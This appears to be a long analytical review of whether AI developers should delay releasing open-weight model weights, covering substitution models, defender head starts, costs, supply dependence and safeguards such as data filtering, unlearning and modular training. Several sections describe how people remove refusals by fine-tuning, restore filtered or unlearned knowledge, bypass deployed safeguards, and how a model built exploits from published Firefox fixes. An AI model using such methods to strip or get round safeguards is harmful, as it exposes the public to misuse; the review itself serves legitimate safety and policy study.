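While the weights are unavailable, sophisticated adversaries and defenders look for substitutes. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate, λ, however long it has been looking. If a group has several independent routes, their rates add. For example, if adversaries would steal a model at a rate of 0.2 a year and get one from a rival at 0.75 a year, their total rate is 0.95 a year.

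Commey's baseline is that total for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The average wait is 1/λ, which is about 13 months for adversaries and about 17 for defenders.

### How much does publication add?

Divide a period of *t* years into *n* short steps. The chance that a group fails to find a substitute in one step is about 1 − λ*t*/*n*, and the chance that it fails in every step is (1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches e^(−λ*t*). Publication would have given the group the capability with certainty, so the share that publication adds by time *t* is

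1 − (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) = e^(−λ*t*).

| Group | Rate per year | Added after 4 months | Added after 1 year | Added after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 73% | 39% | 15% |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 79% | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunists with no substitute | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In this example, sophisticated adversaries would have an 85% chance of already having a substitute after two years. Publishing the weights on the first day would therefore have added only 15 percentage points to their chance of having such a model by then, compared with 25 points for defenders. Withholding the weights would hinder defenders more than it would hinder the most capable attackers.

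That result depends on adversaries finding substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey also gives an example of the reverse, where adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. Publication then adds 82% for adversaries after a year and 22% for defenders. Adversaries can also gain more from publication even when they find substitutes much faster than defenders, if the capability is five times as useful to them.

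Delaying opportunists is the best reason to withhold weights, because publication gives them nearly all their capability. But they can use similar models from other developers unless those are withheld too. At the current lag between frontier and open-weight models in hacking, one company that waited two years to publish would delay opportunists by only a few months. The delay would be the full two years if every developer waited.

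A rival's release also reaches all three groups on the same day. Commey's calculation leaves this out because it treats each group's search as independent.

### Can defenders use a head start in time?

Giving defenders a model early protects people only once the defenders have used it, for example to find flaws and install fixes. Commey assumes that selected defenders finish this work at a constant rate, μ. They get an exclusive head start only if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights at time τ.

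The chance that defenders finish in a brief interval d*t* around time *t* is μe^(−μ*t*)d*t*. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute is e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up the results over the whole window gives

∫₀^τ μe^(−μ*t*) e^(−λ*t*) d*t* = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The table compares windows of two weeks (how long Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights), four months (close to the present lag) and two years. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. In the other columns, defenders are slower and take a year, while adversaries find substitutes either at the baseline rate or in four months on average.

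| Window | μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 | μ = 1, λ = 0.95 | μ = 1, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| Four months | 50% | 25% | 18% |
| Two years | 72% | 50% | 25% |
| No end date | 72% | 51% | 25% |

If defenders take a year to deploy, extending the window from four months to two years raises their chance of a head start from 25% to 50%. Waiting forever would add only one more percentage point. Defenders who deploy in five months would have a 50% chance with just a four-month window, so faster deployment can help as much as waiting 20 more months.

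The faster adversaries find substitutes for withheld weights, the less a longer wait delays them, because they probably already have the capability when the extra time begins. If substitution occurs at a rate of 3 a year, the chance that they still lack the capability is 37% after four months and 5% after a year, so a second year of waiting adds almost no head start. Commey proves that if a head start is the only benefit of waiting, and waiting has a drawback, the best waiting period shrinks towards zero as substitution gets faster.

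The formula understates the value of waiting in one respect, because it measures only how likely defenders are to finish first. A hospital that installs a defence a month after a spy agency gets a substitute can still block later attacks, and the delay keeps opportunists out in the meantime.

Commey recommends tying a defender-first window to achievements such as tested fixes and protected systems. This resembles the readiness test in Marks's protocol.

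### A more favourable result for waiting

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, studied a similar choice and found a stronger case for giving defenders early access. In their model, an attacker only has to find a flaw and build an attack, while a defender has the longer process of fixing the flaw and getting the fix installed. If both sides get the same better AI model, both work faster, but the attacker still has fewer steps. The attack frequency rises from 0.27 when both sides have GPT-4o to 0.34 when both have Claude Mythos Preview.

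Landolt and colleagues found that the best policy for Mythos Preview was to give it to defenders 24 weeks before anyone else, which cut the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. When they varied the assumed abilities of the AI models, giving defenders some period of early access was best in 80–95% of trials for each of four successive pairs of models.

However, the researchers assume that attackers can't find a substitute and get the new model only when its developer publishes it. The 24-week figure also depends on how heavily they chose to penalise delay, and the contest lasts only 48 weeks, so it could not have favoured a two-year window. GPT-5.1, playing a panel of five security experts, estimated how well each AI model performs each step. The result supports a window of some months fairly well when attackers have no other source, but it provides little evidence about a two-year window.

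### When is publication better than control?

Commey also worked out how quickly adversaries must find substitutes before publication becomes better than permanent control. In a simplified version of the model, the threshold is

λ* = ρ × θ/(1 − θ).

Here ρ is the discount rate (0.35 a year in the baseline), which makes later harm count for less. θ is how much worse publication would be than control if adversaries could never get a substitute, divided by the total harm adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start.

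If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so publication is better when adversaries would find a substitute within about 2.9 years on average. If θ is 0.8, publication is better only when their average wait is under nine months. There isn't always a threshold, because opportunists might do so much damage that control is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes, or open weights might be so beneficial that publication is better even if adversaries never find one.

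A fuller simulation compared all four policies, counting misuse, the benefits of access and the harm from being unable to recall the weights. With the baseline numbers, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years. Commey had capped the window at two years and warns against treating its length as a recommendation, so this is not clear support for a two-year delay. The margin was also narrow, with a welfare score of −1.067 against −1.112 for immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access scored −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955.

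Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and repeated this with narrower and wider ranges for each input. The table shows how often each policy came first.

| Best policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

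These percentages are shares of the results from combinations that Commey chose, not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access did much better when the ranges were wider.

The amount of opportunistic misuse made a particularly large difference. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% of cases in the highest quarter. Safeguarded open weights did better when many independent defenders could find and fix problems that a selected group would miss.

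In the baseline, removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, on the assumption that casual users won't bother to remove them. This is one of the more doubtful inputs, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the altered model with everyone else. If that happens quickly, safeguarded weights offer little more protection than minimally restricted ones, and the case for waiting gets stronger.

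Those with access to the weights also need the hardware to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, which a state can afford more easily than a small hospital can. In Commey's simulation of such delays, immediate release with safeguards did better than the defender-first window only if defenders could start using the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries could.

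The benefits of open weights mattered at least as much as the speed of substitution. Controlled access was best in 31.5% of cases when those benefits were small and 6.5% when they were large. A delay that seems sensible for security could therefore still be a mistake if the public loses enough of those benefits.

### Research and private data

With a two-year delay, people would still have open-weight models, but the best one in December 2026 would be about as capable as o1. They would miss out on whatever they could do better with newer weights than with a closed model.

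Scientists who study AI models are among those who most clearly need weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or studies how they work internally, because developers disclose too little about them. Researchers could still study two-year-old weights, but their findings might not apply to the models people currently use.

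Scientists who use AI as a tool lose less because they can pay for a closed model. In *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), physicists estimated that open models were six months to a year behind the frontier and judged them noticeably less useful for theoretical physics. They warned that physicists whose institutions allowed only open models would be at a disadvantage. A two-year lag would probably make this worse, though the physicists were giving their own judgement and did not measure how much research they would lose.

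There is better evidence that recent open-weight models are good enough for some work with private data. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 were among the three that offered the best performance for their price. Testing GLM-5 cost $2.07, while testing GPT-5.5 cost $38.60, and at least one cheaper model did as well as GPT-5.5 or better. A hospital could run either GLM model without sending patient records elsewhere, though the test doesn't show that they are safe to use on patients.

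Open-weight models also do well at some defensive security work. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 0.010 higher on a benchmark of this work than the best closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is well within the margin of error, suggesting that the two performed about equally. Under a two-year rule, a company that couldn't send its security records outside the company would have had to use a much older model.

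Monitoring conflicts with privacy for at least some users. A closed developer can promise not to look at a customer's data, but the safeguards that make closed models safer may require it to keep some. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round its safeguards. It acknowledged that this had real drawbacks for its relations with customers.

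Pesoli and colleagues point out that an organisation running a model privately replaces the fee for a closed model with spending on computers, engineers, maintenance and checking. If a cheaper model makes more mistakes, the extra checking could cost more than the fee. They think open-weight models are most credible in the near term for parts of a job, such as sorting reports or drafting fixes for private code.

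### Prices and competition

Anyone with suitable computers can offer a published model as a service, so companies compete on price. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. However, open models usually matched the performance of the best closed ones within months.

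Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers would have saved in 2025 if they had switched to an open model wherever one was better and cheaper than the closed model they used. Their estimate for the whole market was $24.8 billion, or about 70% of customers' spending. Other assumptions gave figures between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

Customers could have made these savings but didn't. Nagle and Yue estimated that people were already saving only $350 million to $1.23 billion by using open models. OpenRouter also handles less than 1% of the market, and the researchers compared models only on price and test scores. Customers might have had good reasons to prefer a closed model, such as its reliability or the cost of switching.

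Use of open models has grown since then. They accounted for about 20% of the text processed through OpenRouter in Nagle and Yue's data, but Tunguz, an investor, found in June 2026 that their share was 69.1%. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually willing to switch models. Mozilla reported in July that open models had about a third of real-world use and 4% of the revenue.

A two-year delay would probably remove much of the potential saving, because few open models would still match the closed models that people buy. Closed developers would still compete, so prices might not return to their earlier levels. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that open models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models performed best. It suggested that competition may have caused some large price falls, but it didn't show how much open weights had contributed.

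The evidence for wider economic benefits is weaker. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of how open-weight models affect the economy, so they reasoned from similar cases. One study they cite estimates that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Advanced AI models might have a similar effect, but they cost far more to run than most software, and a delay would postpone only the newest models.

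### Dependence on a few companies, or one country

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

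Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and thought the results were minor and that other public models could produce them. Whoever was right about the danger, customers lost the service without warning. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that American developers' main products could be suspended at short notice.

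This is strong evidence that customers of a closed model can suddenly lose access. A hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it. A two-year-old copy might be good enough for routine jobs, so delaying release would weaken this protection without removing it. Customers could also have switched to Anthropic's other models, which remained available, or to another company.

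The harder cases are emergencies in which a closed model refuses to help, as happened to Hugging Face. Commey suggests that operators of essential services keep a tested model on their own machines, though the model need not be public. The developer of a closed model could also offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity it has checked, keep detailed logs and review the use later. These arrangements could meet some of the need for newer weights during a delay, but they favour organisations large enough to set them up in advance.

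Dependence on one country is a separate risk. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese. If the United States stopped releasing open-weight models, people elsewhere would still want cheap models they can adapt, and would mostly get them from China.

Hedlin therefore wants the US government to spend tens of billions of dollars on safer American open-weight models. The prediction is plausible because closed models can't offer the same control, but it may not come true. Even if it did, the dependence would be looser than dependence on a closed service, since China could stop publishing new models but couldn't withdraw old ones. A delay would avoid much of the problem if Chinese developers also followed it, but if only American developers did, it would increase the dependence and do little to slow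 attackers.

### How much evidence should a restriction need?

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the commentator Ben Brooks argues that if open models are kept behind the frontier and the best models become necessary for ordinary work, businesses and public agencies will have to rent them from a few companies. Brooks calls this "digital feudalism" and concludes that governments should permit powerful open models by default, restricting one only when there is good evidence that it poses an unacceptable risk they can't reduce in a less damaging way.

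Brooks points to how many people already adapt open models. By August 2025 developers had shared over 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These figures measure activity, not its value. Most of the original models were also behind the frontier at release, and people evidently still found them worth adapting, so the figures are better evidence against banning open weights than against delaying them.

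Brooks concedes that open models carry a greater risk of misuse, that few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and that those that publish one might later stop. Instead of a delay, Brooks proposes having outside experts test models before release and making developers explain their decisions. Brooks also wants others, such as companies that sell synthetic DNA, to help prevent misuse.

The essay said in August 2025 that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages. That is no longer true of hacking, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. The demand for strong evidence is also risky, because a government could get good evidence that a model is dangerous by watching criminals use it, but couldn't then recall the weights. Brooks's rule works better if testers can find the danger before release.

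The technology industry made a similar case in July 2026, when a US ban on open-weight models seemed possible. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that Anthropic didn't sign the letter and published its own position three days later.

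The letter argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers control their own data. It acknowledges that releasing weights has risks, but argues that defenders need models comparable to attackers'. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The events of June support that warning, and Nagle and Yue's data support the claim about costs, although the letter cites no evidence for either.

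The letter's security argument is weaker against a delay than against a ban. During a delay, defenders can use closed models that are newer than any that attackers can download, so they need the withheld weights only if closed models refuse their requests or they can't send their data to an outside provider. The letter mainly opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions", and it doesn't discuss publishing later.

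The letter also compares open weights with open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. Outsiders can test published weights and discover dangerous behaviour, but nobody fully understands what each of a model's billions of weights does, so they can't read the weights to find a fault and correct it, as a programmer can with source code.

Fortune (2026) questioned whether the companies' support for open models was genuine. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in these models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and cloud companies rent computers to people who download them. Closed developers also benefit from restrictions, because their customers have fewer alternatives. Commey points out that a company can profit from publishing weights while misuse harms others, or profit from withholding them while others lose the chance to defend themselves.

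## Can dangerous capabilities be kept out of a released model?

Developers can probably keep much of the specialised knowledge behind biological weapons out of a model, at least until someone spends the time and money to put it back. Nobody has shown that they can remove a model's hacking skill without removing much of its ability to program.

A two-year delay holds back all of a model's capabilities, including those that clinics, scientists and small companies want to use. If developers could remove the few most dangerous capabilities, they could release the model without waiting.

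People who have a model's weights can try to restore a missing capability by training the model further on text about the subject, or by leaving the weights unchanged and giving the model documents that contain the missing information. A good safeguard has to make both methods difficult.

### Filtering the training data

Most of a model's knowledge comes from the huge amount of text used early in training, so the simplest way to keep out knowledge of a subject is to remove text about it before training starts.

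In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. To filter the data, a program searched each document for specialist terms related to biological threats and approved the roughly 92% of documents with fewer than two. A small AI classifier could then check the rest. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the program had flagged.

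The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of this test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance when they couldn't compare the options. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

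O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps (each step adjusts the weights once), while earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred.

The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so computing costs would stop almost nobody. Finding suitable text may be harder. The test and its collection of documents cost over $200,000 to build, according to their developers, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. But once one attacker has done this work, others can copy the result.

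Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. This is more precise, because an otherwise harmless article may contain one sentence that is useful for causing harm. Models can learn from such fragments, as OpenAI's early model GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases quoted on English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested token filtering with medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because its models were too small to do anything dangerous. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered. Both methods worked better in larger models.

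Rathi and Radford also addressed the worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about. After the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one.

How much further training filtering can withstand depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model with about a billion parameters. After 100,000 tokens of further training, the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many. The two results are hard to compare, because the models and subjects differ and predicting ordinary medical prose is easier than answering questions about obscure facts. But the newer result is a good reason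 not to assume that every filtered model can withstand as much training as O'Brien and colleagues' models did.

Supplying the model with documents defeats filtering much more easily. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models answered well. The researchers point out that anyone who can find such a document could read it without a model's help. This is only partly reassuring, since a beginner might not understand it or know how to combine it with others. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model that knows little about a field may also search it badly. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

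Removing only some of the biological data from a model's training seems to achieve little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological text out of the data for gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, and roughly halved several other biological datasets. Its researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biological data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. With refusals trained out of both, the two models did about equally well on biology.

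According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of two prominent specialised biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, also used filtering, leaving out data on many viruses. Other researchers found that further training on the excluded data could improve some of Evo 2's dual-use capabilities, though nobody knows how capable the model would have been without the filter.

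Outsiders can rarely judge how well companies filter their training data. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that leading developers could afford this kind of research but were "incredibly secretive" about that data.

### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also try to train a dangerous capability out of a model that already has it, which is called unlearning. Most unlearning methods disrupt the model's internal processing of text on the dangerous subject while keeping its processing of other text the same.

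One such method, circuit breaking, addresses the main weakness of filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their filtered models, the models could no longer use dangerous information even when it was included in the prompt. But no combination of defences they tested stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied documents containing the information.

Unlearning is also fragile by itself. Developers of unlearning methods often report that their models withstood training on thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that even the best methods last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to undo unlearning. Attackers may not need dangerous text, since training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking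 in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. This is probably because unlearning mostly hides knowledge instead of erasing it, so a little training brings it back. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Claims about these methods are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and metrics. *TamperBench* (2026) proposes a common set of tests to address this, and tests 21 open-weight models against nine types of attack.

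Glarou and Jaggi tried suppressing medical knowledge during training. They filtered out the documents with the most medical content, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model then needed to match an unfiltered one. The unlearning column is for a filtered model that the researchers also put through unlearning.

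| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the largest model, restoring the knowledge took about 20 times as much retraining after filtering and suppression as after filtering alone. But it still took only 2.09 million tokens, which is about 1.5 million words, or 0.01% of the model's training data. Anyone able to retrain a model could do that. The advantage of adding suppression grew with the size of the model, so it might be a serious obstacle in a model hundreds of times larger. Nobody has published a test at that scale, and Glarou and Jaggi did not try supplying documents.

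### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

With modular training, the developer keeps the dangerous knowledge in one part of the model and can delete that part before publishing the weights. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called GRAM, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

GRAM adds small modules to each layer of a language model, one for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, its shared weights are updated as usual. When it trains on virology text, it uses both the shared weights and the virology modules to predict the next token. Training always updates the virology modules, but it updates the shared weights only some of the time (about half in the main experiment). Much of the knowledge specific to virology therefore collects in the modules. Updating the shared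 weights on virology text more often makes the full model better at virology, but leaves that knowledge less completely separated.

Roland and colleagues used a method called GRAM to train a model with separate modules for particular subjects, which can be deleted after training. The model had 800 million parameters and was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each of the four subjects can be kept or removed, so one training run produced 16 possible versions. Deleting a subject's modules worked about as well as filtering out its data from the start, and the model did almost as well on general text as an ordinary one. GRAM also worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

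Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the deleted subjects with about 500,000 tokens of further training. This restored about as little as it did in a filtered model, whereas the same training mostly reversed unlearning. The attack was small, and they expect a larger one to restore some of the capability. They did not test whether the model could use documents supplied by an attacker. A model without its virology modules is much like a filtered model, so it could probably use such documents just as well as a filtered model can.

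GRAM did much better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half the training data. A filter misses unlabelled virology text, so the model learns it. With GRAM, a module that has begun to specialise in virology seems to absorb much of the unlabelled text. The filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. This advantage matters because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly. But 60% is still high. Some of it reflects a general command of language, so the score doesn't measure how much dangerous knowledge is left.

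A developer that wants only a public version could get much the same result more simply by filtering its training data. GRAM is more useful to a developer that also wants a full version for vetted vaccine researchers or security teams. As in the two-year argument, these users would have a stronger model than the public, but the developer would withhold only knowledge of the dangerous subjects.

In the July 2026 statement that Anthropic published, Amodei mentioned modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, but the technique is still far from practical use. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not applied GRAM to any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The experiments measured only how well the models predicted text, and nobody knows whether post-training would weaken the separation.

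### Why hacking is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works when a capability depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Much of the knowledge about dangerous pathogens is like this, and a model can explain how cells work without it. Filtering works less well against general tendencies, such as writing offensive text, which a model can learn from almost anywhere in the data.

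The separation is imperfect even in biology. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine in their largest model, its performance on biology questions also fell, by about a seventh as much as its performance on medicine. Practical laboratory help may be harder to remove than facts, because working out why an experiment failed also takes general reasoning.

Hacking depends much more on general skills. To find a flaw, a model has to read a program, work out how it will handle unexpected input, test the idea and learn from the error. Programmers do the same when they fix ordinary bugs. A developer could filter accounts of past attacks out of the training data, but a good programming model might rediscover the techniques by reading code. When GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox, it worked from published fixes to the source code, and a model that couldn't understand such fixes would be of little use to programmers.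 Developers also have a commercial reason to keep this skill, since programming is one of the main things their customers pay for.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss supports this view. Extra training on hacking challenges barely improved the model. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools or giving up too soon. If those were the main obstacles, a developer could make a model better at hacking by making it better at long tasks, without any hacking data.

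One of GRAM's removable subjects was cybersecurity, but this is not a clear counterexample because those modules learned from academic papers about security, while ordinary code in most languages went into the shared weights. Deleting the modules made the model worse at predicting such papers. Roland and colleagues did not test whether it also became worse at finding flaws in programs, and they acknowledge that it may be impossible for any method to separate capabilities that overlap this much.

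Removing dangerous knowledge therefore seems most promising in biology, where delaying release offers the least protection. A developer might one day release a model early with its knowledge of pathogens removed, but if the model were good at programming, it would probably still be good at hacking.

### Testing the worst case

Testing a model in the form its developer publishes reveals little about what an attacker could turn it into, so OpenAI attacked its own model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. For this test, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

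The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals almost to zero and left its general ability intact. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser, sets of biology questions and laboratory instructions with deliberate mistakes for it to find. They trained another version on 264 capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges and held back professional-level challenges for the final test.

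The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help creating known threats. The researchers also compared the biology version with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test of the retrained gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
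|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Usually the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking tests | No better on any | Not compared |

The retrained model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. In the simulated company networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one breaking into a live network would probably be noticed. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to what people could do in biology, and published the weights.

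The study is much better evidence than a count of refused requests, but it doesn't establish the worst case. The researchers had little training data, gave the model only simple tools and did not try putting back the biological text they had filtered out. An attacker with better methods might have got further. They also compared the retrained gpt-oss with rival open-weight models they hadn't retrained, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

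Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, accept that OpenAI's approach seems sensible but object that the standard of "no worse than what exists" shifts as new models are released. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests, and the next developer could use those models as its baseline. The paper adds that OpenAI relied on its own framework, with no external oversight.

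Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the danger and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Their comparison with o3 partly does this, because it ties the result to a fixed level that does not rise when a competitor publishes something. But OpenAI chose that level and decided whether its own model had reached it. SecureBio helped with the testing but had no power to stop the release.

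### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in five areas. Three of the problems concern training data. Developers don't know which kinds of harm they can prevent by filtering the data, or how to filter it well across many languages and across text, images and video. They also can't predict when a model will work out something dangerous from harmless material.

Another three problems concern resistance to tampering: making unlearning last, giving a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without confusing it about other things, and stopping it from using harmful documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that training their filtered models on deliberately false biology often increased the models' scores on the threat-related questions. The third problem may be the most important, because the only defence against harmful documents that worked in their tests failed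 once an attacker also retrained the model.

Researchers lack a standard set of attacks for testing how well a model resists tampering. Most have studied only further training, although people can also alter a model by merging it with another or deleting some of its weights. Researchers also don't know which attacks are worth running, or how to check the thousands of modified models already online. It isn't clear that any achievable resistance would matter, since thousands of steps of harmful training may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

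Three other methods would give people partial access to a model before its full release. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, but this slows the model down and attackers might reconstruct the missing layers. The developer could also make the model run only on approved hardware, which would require specialised equipment, or encrypt the model, which is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

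Hidden marks meant to identify a model after release often don't survive ordinary modifications, and methods for working out which model another came from can't yet handle the number of models being uploaded. A developer might one day be able to prove mathematically that it left dangerous text out of its training data, but doing so takes far too much computing to be practical for large models.

Casper and colleagues also checked what developers reported about ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, and only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the weights. None mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Some developers may have done more than they reported, but Casper and colleagues think companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models.

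## How do developers decide when to release weights?

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, because it feared people would use the model for spam and false news. It published successively larger versions and released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Developers now mostly decide by comparing a new model with models people can already use. Some add outside tests or a short delay. None of the rules described below would routinely hold a model back for two years, and none makes release depend on a measure of how prepared defenders are.

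### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. But Z.ai had not expected the model to get so much better at turning flaws into attacks. Cornelißen quotes the model's card, which describes the largest gains as "further up the exploitation chain".

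Z.ai's own tests show the pattern.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on real flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |

During the two weeks, selected security partners worked with the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested it and strengthened its safeguards. The public could already pay to use it through Z.ai's service, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, during the wait, under a licence with almost no restrictions.

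Z.ai released the full model's weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. It had set the date before the evaluation began, so the timing did not depend on the results. The licence was stricter than GLM-5.2's, but not in a way that would deter criminals. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model as a service.

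The extra work on safeguards seems to have achieved little, since Anthropic's researchers easily bypassed them after the release. Within two months, GLM-5.3 had also built working attacks from published Firefox fixes.

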